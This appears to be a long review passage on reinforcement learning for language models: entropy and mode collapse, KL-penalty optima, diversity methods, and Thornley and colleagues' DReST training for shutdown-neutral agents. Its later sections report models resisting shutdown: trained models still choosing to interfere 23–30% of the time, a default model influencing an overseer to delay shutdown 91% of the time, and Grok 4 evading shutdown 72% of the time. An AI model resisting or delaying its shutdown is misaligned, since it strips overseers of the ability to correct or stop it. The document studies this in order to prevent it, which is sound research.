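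*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result without that condition. Once a model gives only correct answers, further policy-gradient updates never reduce, on average, the KL divergence from an even split to the policy. This divergence is very sensitive to the probability of the rarest option.

A common explanation for the loss of entropy is that a model reinforces its most common answers more often because it samples them more often. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving every answer a reward of −1, so that training pushed common answers down more often than rare ones. The updates are still noisy and average to zero, so their theorem predicts that entropy falls on average, through rare but large drops. They observed such drops.

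Subtracting a baseline, such as GRPO's group average, from the reward removes the noise when every sampled answer earns the same reward. A correct critic also removes it. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, training with a baseline slowed the loss of entropy and reached a similar reward.

Another effect needs no noise at all. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse exact gradient ascent on softmax scores. The ratio between the probabilities of two actions $i$ and $j$ changes according to

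$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where the advantage $a_i$ is the action's reward minus the policy's average reward. If A and B earn 1 and C earns 0, the advantage of both A and B equals $p_C$, the probability of C. The log-ratio of A to B then grows at the rate $p_C(p_A - p_B)$, so the likelier of the two gains ground for as long as C remains. Suppose the policy starts with A at 40% and B and C at 30% each. By the time C has fallen to 1%, A has 71% and B has 28%. When C reaches 0.1%, the split between A and B is about 85–15.

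Sinha, Elango and Liu conclude that collapse is inevitable whatever the optimisation algorithm, but the equation doesn't support a claim that strong. If A and B start exactly equal, they stay equal, and if C has disappeared completely, both advantages are zero and the ratio of A to B stops changing. The result also depends on how the algorithm limits step size. Huang and colleagues show that an ideal update with a penalty on KL divergence from the current policy multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. In a language model, all the answers share the same parameters, so neither the equation nor the ideal update fits exactly, and experiments are needed to test whether collapse occurs.

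### Measured collapse in language models

Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in five human languages and programming problems in five programming languages. They first used SFT to produce a nearly even mix of languages. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness, the model favoured Chinese on grade-school mathematics and Spanish on competition mathematics, and it largely returned to Python for programming. The return to Python may partly reflect skill, since the model programs best in Python and C++. The shifts to Chinese and Spanish look more like drift, though the experiment does not separate the two causes.

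Collapse can also be seen when a model gets several attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that under RLVR, Pass@1 often rises while Pass@k falls. The model becomes more reliable at problems it could already solve but loses some of the unusual solutions that extra attempts used to find.

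A fall in total entropy is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also loses entropy. If $\rho$ is the model's accuracy on a prompt, Huang and colleagues show that

$$H(\pi) = h(\rho) + \rho H^{+} + (1-\rho)H^{-}$$

where $H^{+}$ and $H^{-}$ are the entropies among correct and incorrect answers, and $h(\rho)$ is the entropy of being right or wrong, at most 1 bit. As an illustration, let correct answers have an entropy of 20 bits and incorrect ones 60 bits. Raising accuracy from 30% to 80% cuts the total from 48.9 bits to 28.7 without any loss of variety among the correct answers. In their experiments, the entropy among incorrect answers was usually several times that among correct ones. Developers who want to know whether a model has lost acceptable options should therefore measure $H^{+}$, or count distinct correct answers.

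### The optimum under a KL penalty

In language-model training, the reference model for a KL penalty is usually the one that training started from. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, the optimal policy has the form given earlier, with the reward in place of the action value:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a prompt has two acceptable answers, and the reference model gives one 90% of the time and the other 10%. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the rarer answer.

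| $\beta$ | Both answers earn the same reward | The rarer answer earns 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 23.2% |
| 0.0455 | 10% | 50.0% |
| 0.03 | 10% | 75.7% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 99.96% |

With equal rewards, the 90–10 split stays the same at every $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that lowering the penalty therefore does not raise the probability of an acceptable answer that the reference model rarely gives. With unequal rewards, the split depends heavily on $\beta$. If the rarer answer has the higher reward, only one value of $\beta$ gives an even split, and halving that value gives the rarer answer about 90%. At $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two initially equally likely answers more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

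This is why GX-Chen and colleagues say that the objective collapses by design. Learned reward models almost never give two answers exactly the same score, so when the penalty is weak, the optimal policy puts nearly all the probability on one of them. Programs that check answers do produce exact ties, but then the optimal policy keeps any imbalance the reference model had between the tied answers. In both cases the collapsed policy is optimal for the objective, so better exploration or more computing power won't change it.

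They tested equal rewards by training a 3-billion-parameter model to produce a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Under the formula, the ratio of 1s to 2s should stay where it started. But across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs converged on a single number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. Unless the original model was already extremely lopsided, these runs lost more randomness than the optimum requires, and the drift described above is a likely reason.

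The proposed remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward slightly. It picks the acceptable answer that is most likely under the reference model and gives every other acceptable answer a bonus of $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. In the 90–10 example with $\beta = 0.01$, the rarer answer gets an extra $0.01 \times \ln 9$, or 0.022, and the optimum becomes an even split. In many runs with this reward, the model learned to produce 1s and 2s almost equally often. A smaller bonus of 0.0135 would instead make the optimum 70–30 in favour of the common answer.

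These calculations assume that the software optimises the stated objective, which it often does not. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined the formulas that training programs use to estimate the KL penalty from samples. A formula can estimate the penalty correctly on average and still give the wrong gradient. One common arrangement has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without holding the model near the reference. The version popularised by GRPO also gives a biased gradient. GX-Chen and colleagues note that it may in effect penalise the KL divergence in the other direction, from the reference to the model. In the 90–10 example, with a reward advantage of 0.1 for the rarer answer and $\beta = 0.01$, the optimum would then give that answer about 91% of the probability instead of 99.96%. With equal rewards, the split would still be 90–10.

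### Policy gradient, Q-learning and imitation on the same task

Policy-gradient methods can represent a mixture, so they seem better suited to randomising than value-based ones, but a comparison by Wang and colleagues complicates this ranking. They trained a very small, one-layer transformer to find paths through a network of 100 nodes. Given a start and a target, the model writes a sequence of nodes, and any valid path counts as correct. All the reinforcement learning runs started from the same model, which had already learned from example paths.

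Without a KL penalty, policy gradient reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. The number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples for each pair kept falling after that, until the model gave one path per pair. Accuracy on new pairs also fell as training continued. A KL penalty preserved more paths but kept training accuracy lower.

When the only reward was for completing a valid path, Q-learning came to assign equal values to different next nodes, whether or not they led to the target, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. With a reward for each arrival at the target and a penalty for each move between unconnected nodes, it matched policy gradient on the training pairs, did much better on new pairs and kept producing a variety of paths.

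Q-learning gives every good option the same value. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the agent keeps trying all the alternatives, the value of every connected next node that can lead to the target converges to 1, while the values of the others converge to 0 or −1. Sampling one good node doesn't lower the value of another, whereas under policy gradient it lowers the other's probability, because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

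The finding is consistent with the earlier result about greedy agents. Wang and colleagues measured variety by sampling from a softmax over the values, and a greedy agent with the same values would still give one path. Sampling at a low temperature works well here because the good options tie exactly and the bad ones are at least one point lower. The ties depend on the reward, though. If the task discounted later rewards, nodes on shorter paths would have higher values, and low-temperature sampling would choose them more often.

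As expected, SFT matched the proportions in its examples, but further training on them steadily lowered accuracy on new pairs. Q-learning with step-by-step rewards gave the best combination of accuracy and variety in this experiment. The model was tiny and the task had exact ties, so the result shows that this can happen but is weaker evidence that it would happen in a large language model.

### Training towards a chosen distribution

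Rewarding answers one at a time can leave their proportions to chance. To control the proportions, the reward can depend on how often each kind of answer occurs. Sinha, Elango and Liu divide each answer's reward by that answer's frequency in the sampled group. Suppose 14 of 16 samples are A, two are B, and both answers deserve a reward of 1. Each A then earns 1.14 and each B earns 8, so A and B receive the same total credit. In their idealised analysis, the policy settles at probabilities proportional to the original rewards. Rewards of 1, 1 and 0 for A, B and C therefore give the 50–50–0 policy from the three-action example. The shutdown reward from Thornley and colleagues works on a similar principle.

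Kulkarni and colleagues let the developer set a target share for each category of answer. In the simplest version of their method, an answer's extra reward is its category's target share minus the share observed in the group. If the target for Spanish is 20% and half the group is in Spanish, every Spanish answer loses 0.3 in reward. Other versions derive the extra reward from KL divergence or related measures, which correct rare categories more strongly.

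With a target of 20% for each language, all versions came close on mathematics, with a typical error equivalent to missing each share by at most four or five percentage points. A second target gave two languages nothing and the other three a third each, which is like wanting to mix A and B but never take C. The best version's error on mathematics implies that the excluded languages typically received no more than about 2% of answers. On programming, the simplest version did much worse, because the target excluded the model's two strongest languages. A 2% rate is harmless for a choice of language but far too high for an action that must never happen.

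With this control, accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with training for correctness alone, partly because the model had to use languages in which it is weaker.

These rewards also can't recover a category that doesn't appear in the group, because it receives no reward, however much the target favours it. With groups of 16, a category with a 2% share appears in 28% of groups, and one with a 0.1% share in fewer than 2%. Some of Kulkarni and colleagues' runs lost a wanted category in this way, even though SFT had made every category available at the start. Developers therefore need to train a model to produce a behaviour before they can adjust how often it occurs with these rewards.

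Several other methods aim for variety without specifying particular proportions. *FlowRL* (2025) trains a model to match a distribution in which better answers have higher probability, instead of maximising reward. It reports average improvements of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO on mathematics benchmarks. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar target from each group of sampled answers and adds a penalty for departing from it. On a set of hard optimisation puzzles, solution quality was 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On a version with images, it was 43.1%, compared with 38.4%. Mathematical reasoning improved by 2.0%.

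These figures show that keeping alternatives open can produce better answers, but not that the model follows a chosen distribution. A simpler test by Sinha, Elango and Liu, on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, raises doubts about *FlowRL*. Both *FlowRL* and GRPO put most of their probability on one region, while dividing rewards by frequency covered all four and reduced the distance to the target from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the gap was much smaller, 0.00052 against 0.00037.

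Researchers disagree about the cause. Li, Li and colleagues blame the direction of the KL divergence. They argue that *FlowRL* and GRPO minimise the divergence from the policy to the target, which tends to make a policy settle on one peak. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this general view. They argue that a flexible enough policy reaches the same target in either direction, so the objective's choice of target is what matters. *FlowRL*'s target covers all four regions of the grid, so its failure there suggests a problem in the training dynamics. GX-Chen and colleagues' argument doesn't rule this out, because it is about optima.

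Sometimes developers only want to keep the variety a model already has. An ordinary KL penalty can do this, but it lowers reward because it also penalises the shift from wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues' conditional KL penalty compares the trained and reference models only on how they distribute probability among correct answers. If training doubles the probability of every correct answer, their proportions stay the same and the penalty is zero. In tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, a conditional penalty of strength 1 preserved variety about as well as an ordinary penalty of strength 0.3, and accuracy was consistently higher. The method cannot correct a reference model whose proportions were already wrong.

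Preference optimisation needs its own version of these remedies, because a pair that compares a successful attempt with a failed one gives DPO no information about how to divide probability among several successes. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds pairs of successful actions from the same situation and trains the model towards target odds between them. By default, the target odds are the square root of the reference model's odds, so a 90–10 split becomes 75–25. On three benchmarks for agents, this method combined success and variety better than the other training methods tested. It also helped agents recover after the researchers replaced one of their actions.

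### Asking a language model to randomise

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to follow a prompt such as "choose A 70% of the time". To follow it, the model has to give the first token of answer A a probability of 0.7 when it chooses, which is different from stating that it intends to. Raising the sampling temperature doesn't help much either. Kulkarni and colleagues note that temperature and entropy bonuses act on individual tokens and make their probabilities more even, so they cannot target a particular split between kinds of answer.

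Training can teach some of this skill. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model on prompts such as "Name one of the five oceans", rewarding it for matching a target distribution over the options. On new prompts that listed the options, the best result was equivalent to missing an even split by about 12 percentage points per option. Performance was worse when the model had to recall the options itself. At least 9.8% of its answers were then invalid, compared with at most 4.0% when the prompt listed the options.

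*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) compares prompting with training on a more open task. When asked for a shade of blue 100 times, an 8-billion-parameter model gave 18 different shades. With String Seed of Thought, a prompting method in which the model first writes a random string and then bases its choice on it, the model gave only 16. This may be because the string comes from the same token probabilities as the answer, so a model whose answers vary little may also write similar strings each time.

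The developers then trained the model with numbered roles, assigned in the system prompt. Training rewards each role for good answers that differ from the other roles' answers. The trained model gave 40 shades. Without a role in the prompt, it behaves like an ordinary model and gives one good answer. The count shows that the answers varied, but it doesn't show whether each shade came up as often as a developer might want.

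The roles work partly because they bring in variation from outside the model. A developer who needs exact proportions can also draw a random number from 1 to 100, put it in the prompt, and tell the model to choose A if the number is 70 or lower and B otherwise. The model then needs only a deterministic rule, which every training method in this comparison can represent. The scorer can check each answer against its number instead of judging frequencies over many trials. But anyone who can read the number can predict the choice, and anyone who can set the number can control the choice. In a problem like Death in Damascus, an agent that used a number Death could see would do no better than one that always stayed in the same city.

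## Training an agent to be neutral about when it is shut down

The shutdown experiments by Thornley and colleagues are the most complete example of a safety goal determining the choice of algorithm. An agent with almost any goal can usually achieve more if it keeps running, so it may have a reason to resist shutdown, which is dangerous if training has given it a bad goal. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes to remove that reason instead of perfecting the goal. He wants agents to be neutral about when they are shut down, meaning that they won't give up anything to make shutdown come earlier or later.

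### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

A trajectory is the whole course of events from an agent's start to its shutdown, and its length is the time until shutdown. Under the proposal, the agent would have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). It would prefer some trajectories to others of the same length, but have no preference between any two of different lengths.

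"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 1 or 2 before an early shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and then collect a coin worth 3 or 4. Under POST, it decides at random whether to press the button, but always takes the more valuable coin available, which is the 2 if it doesn't press and the 4 if it does.

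A POST agent's lack of preference between short and long trajectories differs from ordinary indifference. If you are indifferent between tea and coffee, adding a dollar to the coffee will make you prefer it. A POST agent prefers a long trajectory worth 4 to a long one worth 3, but when offered either one alongside a short trajectory worth 2, it chooses at random. No single scale of value can produce this pattern, because the short trajectory would have to be exactly as good as both long ones, which differ in value. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete. Several theorems show that agents often have incentives to cause or prevent shutdown, but all of these theorems assume complete preferences, so Thornley wants agents whose preferences are incomplete.

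An agent that simply preferred early shutdown would also be a problem, because it might make sacrifices to hasten its shutdown, for example by misbehaving until someone turned it off.

### From random choice to neutrality

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses randomly between shutdown times in training need not choose randomly whether to resist shutdown in deployment. In training, each option leads to shutdown at a known time. In deployment, every action leaves some chance of early shutdown and some chance of late shutdown, so resisting only changes the odds. They argue that a competent agent would never treat any shutdown time as impossible, because no evidence could then change that belief.

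*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) later tried the proposal on neural networks, and its revised version contains a good example of such a choice. A model drafting a speech has a 60% chance of early shutdown, in which case the draft will score 4, and a 40% chance of late shutdown, in which case it will score 9. The model can spend time changing the odds to 30% early and 70% late, but the draft will then score only 3 or 8. Interfering raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximised expected score would do it. A neutral model would not, because the draft would score one point less whether shutdown came early or late.

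POST says nothing directly about gambles like this one. To get from POST to neutrality, Thornley and colleagues need four further premises:

- *Negative Dominance*: the agent prefers one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.
- *Acyclicity*: the agent's preferences never run in a circle.
- *Non-Arbitrariness*: if the agent has any preferences between gambles whose possible lengths partly overlap, it has them in the clearest cases, where one gamble almost certainly gives a preferred outcome and never gives a worse one.
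- *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts*: if the agent lacks a preference between several things, it prefers not to pay to change their odds.

Together with POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories), the first three conditions imply that the agent has preferences only between gambles with the same set of possible trajectory lengths. Adding the fourth condition implies that the agent is neutral about when it is shut down.

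Two more premises lead from neutrality to never resisting shutdown. *Maximality* is the premise that the agent never picks an option if it prefers another available one, and chooses at random among the rest. *Resisting Shutdown is Costly* is the premise that for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that leaves the same lengths possible, is better for at least one length and is worse for none. This second premise is usually true, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goals, but where it is false, the argument doesn't rule out resistance.

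The argument depends most on the premise about costly shifts. Thornley and colleagues defend it with the example of an ice cream shop that picks your flavour by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't pay the staff a dollar to bias the wheel. They also prove that an agent that violates the premise wastes resources, because it uses them to change the odds when it could have got the same change without them by choosing differently on other occasions.

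Thornley and colleagues' third defence, which is weaker, is that training would discourage an agent from paying to influence a choice it would otherwise make at random. An agent that picks at random between two identical cups of coffee probably does so because its user doesn't care which one it brings, so bribing the barista to hand over the right-hand cup would waste the user's money. But the proposal deliberately rewards random choice between earlier and later shutdown, even when the user would gain more from one of them. A user who gets a better speech from a later shutdown may be glad that the agent paid to delay it, and ordinary training on such tasks could reward the payment. Thornley and colleagues call the whole argument plausible but somewhat speculative.

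### A reward that depends on earlier choices

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and colleagues designed the *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST). The agent plays a series of rounds in environments that look identical. In round $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,N_i(\ell)\,-\,\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\cdot\;\frac{c}{m}$$

Here $\ell$ is the length the agent chooses in this round, $N_i(\ell)$ is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose that length, and $k$ is the number of available lengths. The constant $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, so each earlier choice of the same length shrinks the reward. The term $(i-1)/k$ is the number of times the agent would have chosen each length if it had divided its earlier choices equally. The divisor $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of the chosen length, so the best short trajectory and the best long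 one both initially earn a reward of 1.

Take two rounds, two lengths and $\lambda = 0.9$, and suppose the agent always collects the most it can. The first round earns 1. In the second round, repeating the same length earns $0.9^{0.5}$, or 0.949, and switching earns $0.9^{-0.5}$, or 1.054. An agent that always chooses the same length gets 1.949 in total. An agent that tosses a fair coin repeats half the time and switches half the time, so it gets 2.001 on average. The advantage is small but grows with the length of the series:

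| Policy | Two rounds | 32 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same length | 1.949 | 15.9 |
| 90–10 split at random | 1.968 | 22.9 |
| 60–40 split at random | 1.999 | 32.2 |
| Fair coin | 2.001 | 32.7 |
| One length for the first half, the other for the second | 2.054 | 36.9 |

The last row shows why the agent must not remember earlier rounds. With memory, it could get more reward by following a fixed plan than by flipping a fair coin, so it would have no reason to randomise. Developers who use this reward therefore have to keep the number of the round, logs of past choices and other clues out of the agent's inputs during training.

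Thornley and colleagues give a flawed proof that, for any series of two or more rounds, the policy with the highest expected total divides its choices evenly between the lengths and collects the most it can within each. The even split is the best memoryless policy in both columns of the table, but the general claim is false. With 64 rounds and $\lambda = 0.9$, the settings of their main experiment, choosing by a fair coin earns 66.9 and a 70–30 split earns 67.6. The neglected length becomes so valuable late in a long series that choosing it less often increases the expected total. The proof wrongly assumes that a more even choice in one round can't lower the rewards in later ones.

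The difference is only about 1%, and the trained agents still ended up close to an even split. One possible reason is that an update based on each round's own reward favours, on average, whichever length the policy chooses less often, an effect that disappears only at 50–50. A lower $\lambda$ makes the problem appear in shorter series.

A low $\lambda$ can also make rewards very large. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an agent that chose the same length 63 times and then switched would get a reward of about 3 billion for switching. Thornley and colleagues found that long series with a low $\lambda$ made training unstable, while short series with a high $\lambda$ gave agents too little reason to vary their choices.

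### How the target behaviour decided the algorithm

For the reasons given earlier, Thornley and colleagues ruled out both greedy value-based methods, which cannot mix the two lengths, and softmax over action values, which never fully excludes a worse coin. They chose REINFORCE, in a tabular form that stores separate action probabilities for every situation. Because a policy trained this way can lose its randomness, they also made the agents take random steps during training, half the time at first and almost never by the end. (A rival proposal, safe interruptibility, has the opposite requirement. It suits Q-learning but, they say, does not work with policy gradients.)

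The DReST reward creates a difficulty for actor-critic methods, which larger agents often use. A critic has to predict the return from what the agent observes, but this reward also depends on past choices that the agent cannot observe. Suppose the agent chose the short trajectory in each of the first ten rounds. In the eleventh, the best short trajectory is worth 0.59 and the best long one 1.69, but the agent's observations are the same as in the first round, when both were worth 1. The average values also change whenever the policy does, so the critic's targets keep changing. In a bad case, the policy could swing back and forth between short and long trajectories while the critic's estimates lagged behind.

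Thornley and colleagues recognised that the targets would move but expected this to teach the agent to randomise, as the changing rewards do under REINFORCE. They expected little difficulty beyond having more settings to tune. Cullen and colleagues then trained agents with PPO and A2C to test this.

### What the trained agents did

Both groups used small gridworlds. The agent collects coins until its time runs out, and it can step on a button to get more time. The researchers compared DReST agents with default agents, which received the unadjusted value of each coin as reward.

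They calculated two scores. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, so with two lengths it is 0 for a fixed choice and 1 for a fair coin. It measures random choice, and whether an agent would pay to influence its shutdown needs a separate test. The usefulness score is the fraction of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

$$\sum_{\ell} \Pr(\ell)\;\frac{\text{expected coins given length } \ell}{\text{most coins possible given length } \ell}$$

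An agent that always chooses the short trajectory and takes the best coin in it scores 0 for neutrality and 1 for usefulness.

The table also includes two language models, for which the comparison is the same model before DReST training.

| Agent | Neutrality: comparison | Neutrality: DReST | Usefulness: comparison | Usefulness: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular REINFORCE | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
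| PPO, new gridworlds | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C, new gridworlds | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, new tasks | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new tasks | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

In one gridworld, the ten default tabular agents pressed the button nearly every time, while the ten DReST agents pressed it about half the time. Whether or not they pressed it, the DReST agents usually took the best coin they could reach. DReST agents also came close to the maximum neutrality score in eight other gridworlds. In one of these, both trajectory lengths offered a coin of the same value, yet the default agents always chose the shorter trajectory. In another, the best coin was so far away that neither kind of agent learned to collect it, but the DReST agents still chose their trajectory length at random. Thornley and colleagues trained separate agents for each gridworld,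 so these results do not show whether the behaviour carries over to new ones.

Cullen and colleagues tested this by training each agent on many gridworlds and then placing it in others it had never seen. The critic's moving targets did not prevent learning. The neutrality scores of 0.75 and 0.77 are about what an agent would get by splitting its choices 79–21 and 77–23, respectively, in every gridworld. An entropy bonus can't explain the result, because the default PPO agents also had one and scored zero, while the A2C agents had none.

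The DReST agents' higher usefulness on new gridworlds surprised the researchers. With PPO, agents trained on the default reward did better than DReST agents on the training gridworlds (0.95 against 0.89) but worse on new ones. The researchers suggest that random choices keep an agent from fitting its training gridworlds too closely. Tuning may also have contributed to the PPO result, since they tried 48 combinations of settings for the DReST agents and only 18 for the default agents.

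How neutral the agents were on new gridworlds depended heavily on the training data. Cullen and colleagues started with 34 basic training gridworlds and added reflected, rotated and shifted copies to make 976. In shorter runs with only the basic 34, PPO agents scored 0.85 for neutrality on gridworlds they had trained on but 0.52 on new ones. With all 976, the score on new gridworlds rose to 0.81 for PPO, and from 0.44 to 0.75 for A2C. The algorithm and reward were the same within each comparison, so much of what looked like a failure to learn neutrality came from a lack of varied examples.

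The revised *Towards Shutdownable Agents* trains and tests its language models on multiple-choice questions. A typical prompt asks the model to write a policy memo and offers four options, which pair a good or poor result with either the default shutdown time or extra time. The researchers trained the models on 2,048 such prompts with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares the reward for each sampled answer with the average for the other samples, and then tested them on 500 prompts about other kinds of task. Before training, Qwen gave the options with extra time an average probability of 99.5%, and Llama gave them 78.9%. After training, the figures were 48.7% and 50.2%, and both models gave the poor results almost no probability.

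### Would the models pay to influence shutdown?

The scores so far show that agents learned the behaviour the reward targeted. The more important test used 500 prompts like the speech example, where the model could interfere to make a later shutdown more likely. Training had contained no gambles of this kind. In every prompt, interfering raised the expected score but lowered the score for each length, so a neutral model would never interfere.

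| Model | Mean probability of interfering | Share of prompts where interfering was the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen after DReST | 0.30 | 0.6% |
| Llama before training | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama after DReST | 0.23 | 0% |

The probabilities moved past 0.5 for Qwen and further away from 0.5 for Llama. If the models had simply become more random, the probabilities would have moved towards 0.5 without passing it. Some of what the models learned about choosing between known lengths therefore affected how they chose between gambles, as Thornley's theory predicts.

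The remaining probabilities are too high to be safe. A model that interferes 30% of the time has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent opportunities, and one that interferes 23% of the time has a 93% chance. Always taking the most likely answer would nearly eliminate interference on these prompts, but it would also replace the models' even split between lengths with a fixed choice.

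Three sets of control prompts help show what each model learned. Qwen favoured interfering when it improved the score for every length, was close to indifferent when it carried no penalty, and weakly avoided it when it was worse in every respect. These results are roughly what neutrality requires. Llama was reluctant to interfere even when doing so improved the score for every length, so it seems to have learned a more general aversion to changing its shutdown time.

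The test also did not measure whether the models would give something up to be shut down early, because interfering always made a later shutdown more likely. The researchers compared the trained models only with the original ones, not with a model that received the same amount of training on the same prompts with an ordinary reward, so it is unclear how much of the change is due to DReST. An earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model included such a comparison. Given a chance to influence a human overseer to delay shutdown, the model with default training did so 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. However, a model that had only learned to choose at random whether to do so would score about the same as the DReST model.

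### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that POST makes agents worse at their jobs. He compares a POST agent to someone who reasons that paying tax is pointless because they would be better off keeping the money whether or not they go to jail. This person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a POST agent does as well as it can for each length but ignores that it could choose a better length.

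The usefulness score does not reflect this loss. Suppose the best short trajectory is worth 2 coins and the best long one 100. An agent that always takes the long one collects 100 coins, and one that chooses between them with equal probability collects 51 on average, but both get a usefulness score of 1. Thorstad points out that adding coins to the long trajectory can make the loss arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They chose it because rewarding the total number of coins collected would teach agents to prefer longer trajectories.

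Thornley replies that deployed agents will choose between gambles, where neutrality doesn't require a coin toss. A neutral agent acts as if it could not change the odds of each shutdown time, and does the best it can given those odds. If it expects to run for a week, it can plan a week's work. It loses out only when giving something up to change the odds would have been worthwhile, as in the speech example, where it gets 6.0 instead of 6.5. That loss is much smaller than the coin example suggests, but the loss could still be large on a task that needs an extension. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure the effect.

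Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training. Thorstad thinks the case for worrying about catastrophic resistance is incomplete. He argues that an agent that cares at all about what people want would take an urgent request to shut down as evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. He also discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen models often evaded a shutdown that would have interrupted their task. A plain instruction to allow shutdown reduced the evasion rate to 2% or less in two of them. The third, Grok 4, still evaded shutdown 72% of the time, and only a much stronger instruction brought its rate down to 2%.

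These doubts about how common the problem is are fair, but they don't fully answer the case for a failsafe. POST is meant for agents that have learned bad goals and may not care what people want. Thornley thinks neutrality will be easier to instil than good goals, because it is a simple condition and developers can easily observe which length an agent chose. Neither group has yet tested this. If neutrality is just as hard to instil, the failsafe will tend to fail when other safety training does.

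### Unequal payoffs and larger tasks

The DReST reward divides each coin's value by the most the agent could have collected in a trajectory of the same length. A program can calculate this maximum in a gridworld, but nobody knows it for an agent running a business or doing research.

Thornley and colleagues tested how much this matters by leaving out the divisor and varying the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100, while keeping the coin for the other length at 1. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the neutrality score stayed above 0.5 (a split of about 89–11) as long as the varied coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. Agents therefore still choose somewhat randomly even if developers misjudge the relative payoffs by a factor of ten.

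The limit follows from the formula. With $\lambda = 0.9$, each extra choice of one length lowers its reward by 10% relative to the other, so a tenfold advantage disappears only after about 22 extra choices. With $\lambda = 0.8$, it takes about 10. Lowering $\lambda$ therefore makes the reward tolerate larger errors, but it also causes the instability described above. Thornley and colleagues suggest estimating the maximum from the returns that agents actually achieve. They also argue that a lopsided split would be good enough, because paying to bias a coin is wasteful even if the coin is already biased.

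Scale is a more serious limitation. The gridworlds in the PPO and A2C experiments have only 25 squares, and the language models pick one lettered answer to a question that states every length, score and probability. An agent that works on a computer for hours would have to work out how its actions affect its shutdown, and it might not recognise a choice about shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* proposes to give such agents clear ways to affect how long they run, such as requesting more time, and to apply DReST to those choices. The researchers intend to try this with agents that browse the web and operate computers.

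### What a coin toss shows

Researchers can check the behavioural definition of preference, and it fits ordinary usage. If someone chooses one dish over another 70% of the time, we wouldn't usually say that they have a firm preference and act against it the other 30%. But people who choose at random usually do so because the outcome matters little to them, whereas a DReST agent does so because training rewarded it for varying its answers. The agent might have learned something much narrower than a lack of preference, such as "when a question offers two shutdown times, mix the answers".

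By definition, an agent with that narrow habit lacks a preference between the two lengths. Whether it would also refuse to give something up to get one of them depends on the premise that agents without a preference refuse such trades. Results from the two language models suggest that this premise is only partly true of today's systems. Both models had almost perfect neutrality scores when choosing between known lengths, yet they still gave interference a probability of 0.23 to 0.30 when it meant giving something up. If the premise were fully true of them, that probability would be zero. Developers who want neutral agents will therefore have to test directly whether the agents refuse these trades, instead of inferring it from random choices between lengths, and may have to train for it too.

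### Would a random number in the prompt do as well?

A developer could also use the random-number method from the previous section, by putting a random bit in the prompt and training the model to choose the short trajectory on 0 and the long one on 1. This is a better way to produce an even split than DReST, because it works even if the agent remembers earlier rounds. The developer also doesn't need to equalise the payoffs, because the wrong length earns nothing.

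Training the agent to obey a bit that indicates when it will be shut down is probably a worse way to produce neutrality. When the bit is 0, the agent always chooses the short trajectory, so by the behavioural definition it prefers that trajectory in that situation. The argument for neutrality then doesn't apply, because its premise about costly shifts covers only cases where the agent lacks a preference. The agent might even give up resources to bring about the shutdown time that the bit indicates. And if it receives no bit once deployed, it has not been trained for that situation.

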